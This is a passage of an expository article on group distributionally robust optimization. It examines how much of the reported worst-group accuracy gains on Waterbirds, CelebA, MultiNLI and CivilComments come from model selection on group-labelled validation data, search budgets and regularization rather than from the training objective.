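# How much of group DRO's reported worst-group accuracy gain comes from tuning on group-labelled validation data

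## Group DRO, worst-group accuracy and how a trained model is selected

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) trains a classifier to do well on whichever group in the data it handles worst. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the average loss over all training examples, so the resulting model can have high overall accuracy but fail on a rare kind of input. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) applied group DRO to large neural networks and compared it with ERM on three datasets. Worst-group accuracy rose from 63.7% under ERM to 91.4% under group DRO on bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, from 47.8% to 88.9% on celebrity faces, and from 66.4% to 77.7% on pairs of sentences. Average accuracy was 1.4 to 3.5 points lower under group DRO.

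If a paper reports that group DRO beats ERM by 30 points on the worst group, some of that gain may come from how the model was selected rather than from the training objective. Researchers usually train dozens of models with different settings, score them on held-out data and report one. When the score is worst-group accuracy, this selection favours models that are accurate on that group, whichever objective was used to train them. The distinction matters for annotation costs, because group DRO needs a group label on every training example, whereas selecting among trained models needs labels only on a much smaller validation set.

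### Groups and the two training objectives

A group is a subset of the data, usually one class combined with one value of an attribute. In the bird dataset, the classes are waterbird and landbird and the attribute is the background, water or land, which makes four groups. The attribute is called spurious because it correlates with the class in the training data, but a good classifier should not depend on it. A model that relies on the background gets most training images right but fails on waterbirds that stand on land.

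Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. For a model $f_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$,

$$\text{worst-group accuracy}(\theta) = \min_{g}\ \Pr\big[f_\theta(x) = y \mid g\big].$$

Worst-group accuracy can change almost independently of average accuracy, because the average counts each group in proportion to its size. Blond men make up 0.9% of the training images in the celebrity dataset. On test data with the same proportions, a model that misclassified all of them would lose less than one percentage point of average accuracy, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero.

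Let $L_g(\theta)$ be the average loss over the $n_g$ training examples of group $g$, and $n$ the size of the whole training set. ERM then solves

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i)) \;=\; \min_\theta\ \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{n}\, L_g(\theta),$$

and group DRO solves

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ L_g(\theta).$$

Sagawa and colleagues arrive at the maximum from a broader requirement. They let the test data be any mixture of the groups, with weights $q_g$ that sum to one, and ask for the model with the lowest loss under the least favourable mixture:

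$$\min_\theta\ \max_{q}\ \sum_{g} q_g\, L_g(\theta).$$

The sum is linear in the weights, so it is largest when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss, and the two forms agree. In the weighted form, ERM fixes each group's weight at its share of the training data, which is 1.2% for waterbirds on land, while group DRO shifts weight toward the groups with higher loss.

The training algorithm does this gradually, keeping one weight per group. At each step, it draws a training example and multiplies the weight of that example's group by $\exp(\eta_q \ell)$, where $\ell$ is the current loss on the example and $\eta_q$ is a step size. It then rescales the weights to sum to one and takes an ordinary gradient step on the model, scaled by the group's weight. Groups with a high loss gain weight until the model improves on them. Training time differs by less than 5% from that of ordinary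 training for the same number of epochs (passes through the training data).

Group DRO minimizes the worst-group loss on training examples, whereas papers report worst-group accuracy on test examples. A large network can bring the training loss of every group close to zero at once. Both the average loss and the worst-group loss are then close to zero, which leaves group DRO little to trade off. This is why regularization matters so much in the original experiments.

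### The four standard datasets

Most of the evidence comes from four datasets.

| Dataset | Task | Spurious attribute | Training examples | Smallest training group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | water or land background | 4,795 | 56 (waterbirds on land) |
| CelebA | blond or not blond | male or female | 162,770 | 1,387 (blond men) |
| MultiNLI | entailment, neutral or contradiction | negation word in the second sentence | 206,175 | 1,521 (entailment with negation) |
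| CivilComments, four coarse groups | toxic or non-toxic comment | mention of any demographic identity | 269,038 | 12,731 (toxic, no identity mentioned) |

Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of one photo collection and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class have the matching background, which gives 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. (The table of group sizes in Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, swaps the two bird classes.) The 1,199 validation images and 5,794 test images split each class evenly between the two backgrounds, so half of them show a bird on the "wrong" background, against 5% in training. Sagawa and colleagues wanted enough rare cases to measure accuracy on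 them, and they warn that tuning on a skewed validation set would probably be harder and noisier. The even split also means that a plain average over the validation set gives the rare groups far more weight than it would over a random split of the training data.

In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, 24% of the women and 2% of the men in the training set are blond. The validation set has 19,867 images and keeps the natural proportions, because researchers can't generate more photographs of blond men to balance it.

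Each example in MultiNLI is a pair of sentences, and the model has to classify whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Crowdworkers often used "no", "never", "nobody" or "nothing" when they wrote contradictions. Idrissi and colleagues found that 76% of the training pairs with such a word are contradictions, compared with 30% of the pairs without one. The smallest group is not always the worst. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) reports that ERM had its lowest accuracy, 67.9%, on neutral pairs with a negation word, a group with 1,992 training examples. Its accuracy was 80.4% on entailed pairs with a negation word, which are a smaller group. The worst group depends on the model, so two models in the same table may have their worst-group accuracy on different groups.

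CivilComments has the least consistent setup of the four datasets, so its worst-group accuracies need care when compared across papers. It contains online comments, and the attribute records mentions of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religion, Black and White. The benchmark collection *WILDS* (2020) scores models on 16 groups, one for each combination of identity and class. These groups overlap because one comment can mention several identities, and group DRO is not designed for overlapping groups. Liu and colleagues therefore trained it on the four coarse groups in the table and scored it on the 16. They say the group DRO model in *WILDS* was trained with only one attribute, whether a comment mentioned the Black identity. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, list a different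 version of the data, with all eight attributes, 148,304 training comments and a smallest group of 1,003.

### The methods that group DRO competes with

Several other methods aim to improve worst-group accuracy without group labels on the training set. CVaR (conditional value at risk) DRO minimizes the average loss over the fraction $\alpha$ of training examples that currently have the highest loss. If $\alpha$ is close to the share of the smallest group, this loss is an upper bound on the worst-group loss, whatever the groups are. The objective as Liu and colleagues write it doesn't include groups, although Idrissi and colleagues list CVaR DRO among the methods that use attribute information.

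Learning from Failure (LfF) trains two networks side by side. The first network's loss favours examples that are already easy, so the network relies on the spurious attribute. The second is trained with more weight on examples that are hard for the first. Just Train Twice (JTT), from Liu and colleagues, is similar but trains its models in sequence. It trains an ERM model for a few epochs, then trains a final model on data in which each training example the first model got wrong is repeated many times. The number of early epochs and the number of repetitions are two further settings to choose.

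The simplest alternatives to group DRO only change the proportions of the data. Subsampling discards examples at random until all classes, or all groups, are as small as the smallest. Reweighting keeps every example but changes how often the training procedure draws it, so that each batch is balanced on average. Both methods can balance classes, which requires only the class labels that any classifier needs, or groups, which requires group labels on the training set. On Waterbirds, subsampling by group leaves four groups of 56 images, or 224 out of 4,795. In the notation above, reweighting by group fixes all the weights $q_g$ at the same value, whereas group DRO keeps adjusting them.

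Of these methods, only group DRO and the group versions of subsampling and reweighting need group labels in training. ERM, CVaR DRO, LfF, JTT and the two forms of class balancing do not.

### From many trained models to one reported number

Sorting methods by their training labels leaves out what happens after training. A configuration is one setting of all hyperparameters, such as learning rate, regularization strength and batch size, together with the epoch at which training stops. A method's search budget is the number of configurations tried for it. A selection rule is the validation score used to choose one configuration.

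Idrissi and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 86.9% for group DRO on CelebA. They drew 50 random combinations of learning rate, weight decay (a form of regularization) and batch size. With each combination they trained five networks for 60 epochs, varying the order of the data and the random starting values of the last layer. For this one result, they therefore ran 250 training runs and, with one candidate per epoch, had 15,000 candidate networks. They chose among them by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. The winning combination had a learning rate of 0.00001, a weight decay of 0.0001 and a batch size of 64, and its five runs stopped after 15.4 epochs on average. The 86.9% is the mean worst-group accuracy of those five runs on the test set, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points.

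Group labels can enter this sequence at three places, and each is a separate requirement.

- **Training set.** The labels tell the optimizer which loss to push down. On CelebA this means 162,770 labels, and only the group-based methods need them.
- **Validation set.** Here they tell the researcher which configuration to keep. CelebA has 19,867 validation images. The need comes from the selection rule, so it can arise for any training method, ERM included.
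- **Test set.** Without labels on the 19,962 test images nobody can compute a worst-group accuracy, so every study that reports one has them.

A paper can thus correctly say that a method trains without group labels even though its reported accuracy depends on them through model selection. The *WILDS* paper acknowledges in a footnote that its own ERM baselines use group labels in this way, though only "very mildly". *Contextures* (2025) is more critical and calls selection by worst-group validation accuracy an oracle strategy, because group membership may be unknown in a real application.

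The CelebA example uses worst-group selection, which keeps the configuration with the highest worst-group accuracy on a group-labelled validation set. The usual alternative, average-accuracy selection, keeps the configuration with the highest overall validation accuracy. It is a form of label-free selection, which means any rule that needs no group labels on the validation set. Selecting by worst-class accuracy, the accuracy on the class where the model does worst, is also label-free because it needs only class labels. *ShakyPrepend* (2026) points out that with several groups there are many natural criteria for tuning, and a researcher has to choose one.

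Current papers use different selection rules, and some use more than one at a time. In one experiment, *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) chooses each method's robustness parameter by worst-group validation accuracy, which requires group labels, and the epoch by lowest mean validation loss, which does not. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) varies the rule across methods. It uses worst-group selection for its group-based robust baselines, with true groups where these exist and estimated groups otherwise. It selects two tree-based methods, XGBoost and CatBoost, by validation log-loss, and runs the plain ERM network with fixed hyperparameters from earlier work. There may be good reasons for each choice, but a gap between the robust baselines and the ERM network in such a comparison combines the effects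 of changing the training objective, the selection rule and the search budget.

To separate these, write $A(m, s)$ for the test worst-group accuracy of training method $m$ under selection rule $s$. The training effect is the change in $A$ when the method changes and the rule stays the same. The selection effect is the change when the rule changes and the method stays the same. Suppose a paper compares group DRO under worst-group selection with ERM under average-accuracy selection. The gap splits into

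$$A(\text{DRO}, \text{worst}) - A(\text{ERM}, \text{avg}) = \underbrace{A(\text{DRO}, \text{worst}) - A(\text{ERM}, \text{worst})}_{\text{training effect}} + \underbrace{A(\text{ERM}, \text{worst}) - A(\text{ERM}, \text{avg})}_{\text{selection effect}}.$$

The split between training and selection depends on which is changed first. In an invented example, ERM scores 60% under average-accuracy selection and 75% under worst-group selection, while group DRO scores 70% and 90%. The gap between 60% and 90% is 30 points, and by the formula, training and selection contribute 15 points each. If the method is changed first, under average-accuracy selection, and the selection rule second, training contributes 10 points and selection 20. The splits differ because selection helps group DRO more than ERM in this example. Reporting all four scores shows this difference, which a single percentage for "the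 share due to tuning" would hide.

Sagawa and colleagues selected both ERM and group DRO models by worst-group validation accuracy, so their gaps of 28, 41 and 11 points are training effects in the sense just defined, at the search budget they chose. The gaps therefore can't be explained by only group DRO using group labels in validation. A wider search might still have found better ERM models, and the comparison doesn't show how much of its worst-group accuracy group DRO would keep without group labels for model selection.

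## How selection alone can raise worst-group accuracy

The gain in worst-group accuracy from selection alone depends on how much the trained models differ on the worst group, how closely the selection score follows those differences, and how many models the researcher tried. A rough calculation shows that this gain can exceed ten percentage points.

### Why average accuracy hides a small group

Blond men make up only 0.9% of CelebA, so a 40-point change in accuracy on them moves average accuracy by 0.009 × 40 = 0.36 points. Suppose one configuration classifies 80% of blond men correctly and another only 40%, but the second is 0.4 points more accurate on everyone else. Selecting on average accuracy would then favor the second. A slightly different learning rate could easily produce that 0.4-point difference. The comparison is also noisy, because the standard error of overall accuracy on CelebA's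 19,867 validation images is about 0.15 points for a model that is 95% accurate.

Selecting on average accuracy can also reject settings that trade some of it for better worst-group accuracy. Group DRO made this trade in the original experiments, and some settings of a single method may make a similar one. In *Shaky Prepend*, Zhang, Hsu and Balakrishnan (2026) simulated a regression task in which improving the fit on one group lowers the total loss but can raise the loss on a smaller, overlapping group. With 26,000 training points per run, tuning on worst-group loss gave better worst-group results than tuning on total loss, but a higher total loss.

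The problem is milder on Waterbirds because its validation set contains many more of the rare cases. Waterbirds make up 23% of the training images. If their share of the 1,199 validation images is similar, the set contains roughly 140 waterbirds on land, or just under 12% of the total. A 40-point change in accuracy on this group would then move the average by about 4.6 points.

### The expected gain from choosing the best of N configurations

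Consider one training method and its many possible configurations. Let $T$ be a configuration's true worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on unlimited new data, and let $S$ be the validation score used for selection. Across configurations, $T$ has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $t$, and its correlation with $S$ is $r$. If $T$ and $S$ are jointly normal, and $S$ has mean $\mu_S$ and standard deviation $\sigma_S$, then

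$$\mathbb{E}[T \mid S] = \mu + r\,t\,\frac{S-\mu_S}{\sigma_S}.$$

A configuration that scores one standard deviation above the mean is thus, on average, $r \times t$ points better than a typical one.

Now the researcher draws $N$ configurations independently and keeps the one with the highest score. Let $m(N)$ be the expected maximum of $N$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 1.16 for 5 draws, 1.77 for 16 and 2.25 for 50. The selected configuration's expected advantage over a typical one is

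$$\mathbb{E}[T_{\text{selected}}] - \mu = t \times r \times m(N).$$

Group labels on the validation set raise $r$, because the researcher can then measure worst-group accuracy directly. A larger search budget raises $m(N)$ with diminishing returns, and $m(N)$ is still only 3.24 at 1,000 configurations. A method whose worst-group accuracy depends heavily on its hyperparameters has a larger $t$.

The same formula gives $t\,(r_{\text{worst}} - r_{\text{avg}})\,m(N)$ as the selection effect of moving from average-accuracy to worst-group selection. This effect is zero for a single configuration and grows with the number of configurations tried. It can therefore differ between two papers with the same data and methods if one compares three configurations and the other fifty.

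For example, suppose $t$ is 8 points and the validation score equals the true worst-group accuracy plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 3 points. Then $r = 8/\sqrt{8^2+3^2} \approx 0.94$. For average-accuracy selection, assume $r = 0.2$.

| Configurations tried | $m(N)$ | Gain with $t=8$, $r=0.94$ | Gain with $t=8$, $r=0.2$ | Gain with $t=3$, $r=0.71$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
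| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 13.2 | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 16.8 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

If two equally good methods, both with $t = 8$, are selected by worst-group accuracy, the one given 50 trials finishes 8 points ahead of the one given 5 because of the budget alone. Selecting from 50 trials without group labels gains 3.6 points, less than selecting from 5 trials with them. The selection effect is about 7 points at 5 configurations and 13 at 50.

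The last column describes a less sensitive method with the same 3 points of validation noise. Its $r$ is lower because the noise is as large as the true differences between configurations. If both methods start from the same mean and get 50 trials, the sensitive one finishes 12 points ahead. This lead is real and counts as part of the training effect defined earlier, since both methods use the same selection rule. But it requires group labels and enough trials to find the good configurations. With one randomly chosen configuration each, the two methods have the same expected accuracy.

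Sensitivity to hyperparameters varies widely between models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) ran random hyperparameter searches on language models of different sizes. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. They also tested how many configurations they needed to detect a scaling law, a regular fall in loss as models and data grow. They found no law with 4 or 16 configurations per size, an imprecise one with 64, and an accurate fit only with 256. These thresholds are for loss, so they don't carry over to worst-group accuracy, but they show that a small search can miss a real pattern.

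### Where the normal model fails

The gains in the table are illustrative. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a method that averages 90% can't gain 16.8 points. The formula also overstates what very large budgets can gain, because a normal distribution has no upper limit, whereas a real search approaches a best achievable score. In *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, Lourie, He and Cho (2025) trained 1,024 configurations in each of three settings, including a language model fine-tuned on MultiNLI. The best scores, covering a third to half of the search space, followed the distribution expected from a quadratic surface with a finite optimum, plus normal noise from random seeds.

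Failed training runs also distort the formula's estimate. Suppose a third of all configurations have a worst-group accuracy of 0% and the rest have 80%. The mean is 53% and the standard deviation is 38 points, so the formula predicts a gain of 85 points from perfect selection among 50 trials. The true gain is at most 27 points, because no configuration exceeds 80%. A standard deviation measured across configurations is only useful here if the distribution is roughly symmetric.

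$N$ is also hard to determine. Idrissi and colleagues had 15,000 candidate networks for group DRO on CelebA, but these came from only 50 combinations of hyperparameters. Neighbouring epochs of one run produce similar models, so the networks count as far fewer than 15,000 independent draws. The error from misjudging $N$ is limited because $m(N)$ grows slowly. Replacing 50 with 1,000 increases $m(N)$ by less than half.

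### How noisy a small group's accuracy is

The 3 points of noise in the example are realistic. If a model's true accuracy on a group is $p$, its measured accuracy on $n$ images has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is 3.1 points for 133 images and a true accuracy of 85%. Each of the two waterbird groups in the Waterbirds validation set has about that many images, by the estimate above. CelebA's validation set is more than 16 times larger, but at the training proportions it contains only about 170 blond men, so the standard error for that group is still 2.7 points at the same true accuracy.

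The noise is usually smaller than this when researchers rank configurations, because they score all of them on the same images. An unusually hard sample lowers every score and leaves much of the order intact.

In the example, using a quarter of the images, about 33 in the smallest group, doubles the noise to 6 points but reduces the gain from 50 trials only from 16.8 to 14.4 points. The correlation with true worst-group accuracy falls from 0.94 to 0.80. Worst-group selection remains the better rule as long as this correlation is higher than that of average accuracy, which is easy to achieve if average accuracy has a correlation of 0.2. If it has a correlation of 0.8, which is more likely on a validation set with many rare cases, average accuracy becomes the better rule once the noise exceeds 6 points.

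Zhang and colleagues found such a reversal when they cut their simulation to 260 training points per run. Tuning on worst-group loss became unreliable, and for one randomized method it led to a higher worst-group loss than tuning on total loss did. They advise tuning on the target metric when validation data are plentiful, but say total loss is often more reliable when validation data are scarce. Experiments that shrink the validation set could show where tuning on the target metric becomes unreliable on the standard datasets.

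### Two biases in the reported score

The configuration with the highest validation score is usually good, but it also tends to have been lucky on the validation images, so its score tends to overstate its true accuracy. In the example with 50 trials, the winner's validation score is on average 19.2 points above a typical configuration's, of which 16.8 points are true accuracy and 2.4 are luck. If all 50 configurations were equally good, the winner's score would still be 6.7 points too high, with no gain in true accuracy.

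A separate test set removes this error, because its images had no influence on the choice. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) makes the same point about hyperparameter search in general. The selected configuration's validation error is a biased estimate, and a further held-out set gives an unbiased one. Correcting the validation score instead is difficult. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) explains that, for most problems of interest, no estimator of the best option's expected value is unbiased in every case. If nobody used the test set to select the model, a high test score after a long search therefore reflects how well the model really performs, but it is a mistake to credit all of that score to the training objective.

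A longer search can end with a worse model. Schneider and colleagues call it overtuning when a search's final choice has a higher true error than a configuration that led earlier. They reanalysed search data from seven published collections, leaving out runs in which tuning barely improved the test score. About 60% of the remaining runs had no overtuning, but in about 10% it left the final configuration no better than the starting one. Two collections had overtuning in more than half of their runs, while another had almost none. They consider small datasets a particular concern. That concern applies to the worst-group score, which even on CelebA depends on fewer than 200 validation images.

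Taking the minimum over groups causes a bias in the opposite direction. Each group's measured accuracy $\hat A_g$ is an unbiased estimate of its true accuracy $A_g$, but the lowest of several noisy values is often one that bad luck pushed down:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_g \hat A_g\big] \le \min_g A_g.$$

If two groups have the same true accuracy and independent errors with a standard deviation of 3 points, the lower measured value is on average 1.7 points too low. With four such groups, it is 3.1 points too low. The bias almost disappears if one group is clearly worse than the others. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) describes a related effect, in which common measures of disparity between groups exaggerate the disparities, especially when some groups have a large sampling variance.

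Test scores also have this second bias, which probably puts group DRO at a slight disadvantage because several of its groups can end up close to the minimum, whereas an ERM model often has one group far below the rest. Waterbirds has 5,794 test images, which gives roughly 670 in each waterbird group if the class shares match the training set. Two groups of that size, each with a true accuracy of 85%, would produce a bias of about 0.8 points.

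### Reporting results as a function of search budget

If the expected accuracy of the selected model depends on the number of trials, a score without that number is hard to interpret. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting a curve instead: the expected validation score of the best of $n$ configurations, for every $n$ up to the number tried. If one random configuration scores at most $v$ with probability $F(v)$, the best of $n$ does so with probability $F(v)^n$. A researcher who has already tried $B$ configurations can sort their scores from lowest, $V_{(1)}$, to highest, $V_{(B)}$, and estimate the curve without further training:

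$$\hat V_n = \sum_{i=1}^{B} V_{(i)}\left[\left(\frac{i}{B}\right)^{n} - \left(\frac{i-1}{B}\right)^{n}\right].$$

This does not require a normal distribution. In one example, they ran 50 random trials each of logistic regression and a convolutional network on a sentiment dataset. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy with up to about 10 trials and the network with more, so a paper could have reported either model as better, depending on how many trials it ran. Few papers reported enough for readers to check this. Of 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 language-processing conference, 74% reported the best hyperparameters, but only 10% reported the number of trials and 8% the ranges searched.

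Dodge and colleagues conclude that if the method with the smaller tuning budget wins, more search for it would not change the result, but if the method with the larger budget wins, the cause may be the method, the budget or both. Equal numbers of trials don't guarantee a fair comparison either, because the search spaces differ and researchers know better ranges for familiar methods. Idrissi and colleagues, for instance, gave every method 50 combinations of settings, although ERM had four settings to tune and JTT had six.

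Later work disputed how to estimate the curve, but not the idea itself. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the estimator above is too low on average. It treats the $n$ trials as draws with replacement from the observed scores, so it can draw a mediocre score twice and miss the best one. With 25 trials per model, this bias made the worse of two text classifiers look better at the largest budgets. Nominal 95% confidence intervals from resampling contained the true value only about 70% of the time by $n = 20$. Their alternative estimator averages the maximum over all subsets of $n$ different trials, which removes the bias.

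In reply, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) showed in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* that the unbiased estimator has the highest variance. They repeatedly drew 15 to 30 trials from 100 real ones for each of two models, and the unbiased estimator led to the wrong choice of model more often than the original estimator did. In a separate simulation, they drew scores from a normal distribution with a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 7 points, cut off at 0 and 100%, which resembles the statistical model used above.

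The choice of estimator may matter less than the number of trials. In *Show Your Work with Confidence*, Lourie, Cho and He (2023) took two samples of 25 trials from the same searches and reached opposite conclusions about whether one text classifier ever beats the other. Differences between the estimators were small by comparison. Lourie et al. therefore constructed confidence bands that contain the whole curve with a stated probability, for any continuous distribution of scores. They prefer the median of the best score to its mean, because a band for the mean is uninformative if the score has no known limits. With 48 trials per model, the 80% confidence bands were narrow enough to separate two language models on MultiNLI at every budget.

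All of these curves show the score that the search maximizes. For worst-group accuracy, that score would include the luck that helped the selected configuration come first on the validation data. The curves also would not work for average-accuracy selection, where the search maximizes average accuracy but the score of interest is worst-group accuracy. Sorting the configurations by the selection score and replacing each $V_{(i)}$ in the formula with that configuration's worst-group accuracy on the test set fixes both problems. The sum then estimates the expected worst-group test accuracy after $n$ trials under that selection rule. With a single search per method, this gives all four values of $A(m,s)$, for ERM and group DRO under both rules, at every budget up to $B$.

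## How the original group DRO experiments were tuned

Sagawa and colleagues first trained ERM and group DRO at a few fixed settings to find out when group DRO helps. They then searched over settings and, for each method, kept the model with the highest worst-group validation accuracy. This produced the gaps of 28, 41 and 11 points between the two methods. At the usual settings, group DRO gave almost no advantage on two of the three datasets, so its reported gains depend on the tuning.

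### Why group DRO needs regularization

The experiments started from the pretrained image network ResNet50 for Waterbirds and CelebA, and the pretrained language model BERT for MultiNLI. With standard settings and long training, worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds (300 epochs) was 60.0% for ERM and 76.9% for group DRO. On CelebA (50 epochs) it was 41.1% for both methods, and on MultiNLI (20 epochs) it was 65.7% for ERM and 66.4% for group DRO.

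Both methods classified at least 99% of the training examples in every group correctly but made errors on new data. Sagawa and colleagues' slides give ERM's test error on Waterbirds as 0.4% for landbirds on land, 5% for waterbirds on water, 21% for landbirds on water and 40% for waterbirds on land. The network had learned the 56 training photographs of waterbirds on land but often failed to recognize new ones.

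Group DRO can't correct this, because it only responds to training loss. It multiplies each group's weight by $\exp(\eta_q \ell)$, which is close to 1 for every group once all the losses are close to zero, so the weights almost stop changing. The gradients are also tiny by then. Even with a weight of 0.9, a rare group with a loss of 0.001 adds only 0.0009 to the objective.

This argument is consistent with the 17-point gain on Waterbirds, because two networks that fit the same training data can make different predictions on new images, and group DRO's weights affect training until the losses reach zero.

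Sagawa and colleagues then used two methods to stop the networks from fitting the training data perfectly. The first was a stronger $\ell_2$ penalty, which adds $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$ to the loss and keeps the parameters small. They raised $\lambda$ from the standard 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. The second was to stop training early, after one epoch for the image networks and three for BERT.

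| Dataset and setting | ERM, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 100.0 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds, strong $\ell_2$ | 35.7 | 21.3 | 97.5 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 7.1 | 6.7 | 74.2 | 86.0 |
| CelebA, standard | 99.9 | 41.1 | 100.0 | 41.1 |
| CelebA, strong $\ell_2$ | 40.4 | 37.8 | 93.4 | 86.7 |
| CelebA, early stopping | 14.2 | 25.0 | 85.1 | 88.3 |
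| MultiNLI, standard | 99.9 | 65.7 | 99.0 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 78.6 | 66.0 | 83.3 | 77.7 |

*Worst-group accuracy in percent.*

A network that can't fit every training example misclassifies some, and the objective determines which ones. ERM had low accuracy on the rare groups because errors there raised the average loss only slightly. Group DRO kept training accuracy roughly even across groups, and with regularization most of that accuracy carried over to new images. On CelebA, the strong penalty cut the difference between group DRO's training and test accuracy on the worst group from 59 points to 7.

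The largest gap in the table, 79 points on Waterbirds with early stopping, is a poor measure of what group DRO adds. Most of it arises because ERM's worst-group accuracy falls to 6.7% at a setting nobody would choose for ERM. The gap is 26 points when each method uses its best setting of the three.

Sagawa and colleagues tried seven $\ell_2$ penalty strengths from 0.01 to 10 on MultiNLI, and worst-group accuracy stayed about the same or fell. By contrast, *STaR-DRO* (2026), which presents a later method with a similar objective, reports that a stronger penalty lowered every group's validation loss on the language model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The group losses ranged from 0.22 to 0.34 before the increase and from 0.21 to 0.29 after it, so the range shrank by a third, although the paper describes it as roughly halved.

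With the strong penalty on CelebA, group DRO also worked with imprecise group labels. Sagawa and colleagues replaced the attribute "male" with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses and smiling, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups fell from 86.7% with the exact labels to 78.9%. They compare the 78.9% with ERM's 37.8% at the same penalty, but the 47.8% that ERM reached with better tuning is a fairer comparison.

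### How the fixed settings were chosen

For the regularized settings in the table, Sagawa and colleagues tuned the learning rate for ERM and reused it for group DRO, which if anything favours ERM. For each dataset and penalty, they chose the highest rate at which training remained stable. This was 0.001 on Waterbirds and 0.0001 on CelebA with the standard penalty, and 0.00001 on both with the strong one.

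Sagawa et al. chose the ℓ2 penalty by how well it controlled overfitting. A value of 0.1 was enough on CelebA but not on Waterbirds. This criterion suits group DRO, which needs a network that does not fit every training example. The same penalties lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy on both datasets. They trained BERT for three epochs, as its developers recommended.

All image models also used a batch size of 128, a momentum of 0.9, a constant learning rate and no data augmentation (random changes to the training images). Sagawa and colleagues avoided the usual learning-rate schedule because they expected it to affect the methods differently.

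Tying one learning rate to each penalty leaves many combinations untested, and they may matter. *Rank2Replace* (2026) tested group DRO with three learning rates and three values of weight decay, the usual name for the $\ell_2$ penalty in training software. Raising weight decay from 0 to 0.1 increased worst-group accuracy from 53.4% to 58.2% at a learning rate of 0.0001, but lowered it from 58.3% to 49.3% at 0.001. Without weight decay, mean accuracy over groups varied by 0.5 points across the three learning rates, while worst-group accuracy differed by 4.9 points between 0.0001 and 0.001. A researcher who looked only at the mean would have had little reason to prefer either of these two rates.

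Group DRO's results are also sensitive to the stopping epoch. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen, 2022) plots group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds during training. After about 100 epochs, the validation accuracy became unstable, although training accuracy stayed near 100%. The paper therefore restricts group DRO to the network's last layer, where it has less capacity to memorize small groups.

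The fixed-setting results also show why the selection rule could matter so much for group DRO. On CelebA, its average test accuracy was 94.7% with standard settings, 93.5% with the strong penalty and 91.8% with early stopping. Choosing among these three models by average accuracy would have kept the standard one, which had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%, instead of the one that reached 88.3%.

### The group adjustment

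Regularization reduces overfitting in general, but small groups still overfit more than large ones. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a term to each group's loss:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \left\{ L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\}.$$

The term stands in for the expected difference between training and test loss, which in standard statistical bounds shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. Because the term has no gradient with respect to the model's parameters, it affects training only by changing which group counts as the worst, and so how much weight each group gets.

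On Waterbirds, setting $C = 2$ adds 0.27 to the loss of the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to that of the 3,498 landbirds on land. Group DRO then treats the smaller group as the worse of the two until its training loss is about 0.23 lower than the larger group's. ERM and reweighting by group both use fixed group weights, so the added terms would sum to a constant and have no effect on training. Neither method therefore has an equivalent setting to tune.

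Sagawa and colleagues tried whole numbers from 0 to 5 for the group adjustment $C$ and kept the value with the best worst-group validation accuracy. With no adjustment, waterbirds on land had the largest generalization gap and the lowest accuracy. At $C = 2$ the groups were balanced, and at $C = 4$ the small groups improved at the expense of the large ones. The adjustment raised worst-group test accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, which removed more than a third of the errors, and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. All the CelebA percentages are consistent with a test group of 180 images, so the gain there would be two more images classified correctly.

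The 5.9-point gain on Waterbirds thus depends on both the training objective and a search over six values of $C$, scored with group labels. Average accuracy, weighted by the group proportions in the training set, fell from 96.6% with no adjustment to 93.7% with $C = 2$. Selecting by average accuracy on a validation set with those proportions would probably have favoured no adjustment.

Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, kept the adjustment in a variant of group DRO that uses estimated group probabilities instead of fixed labels. They too selected models by worst-group validation accuracy.

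### The comparison on a shared grid

The fairest comparison in the original work adds a third method, reweighting by group, which the paper calls upweighting. Sagawa and colleagues used the same grid of $\ell_2$ penalties for all three methods and evaluated every model at the epoch with the best worst-group validation accuracy.

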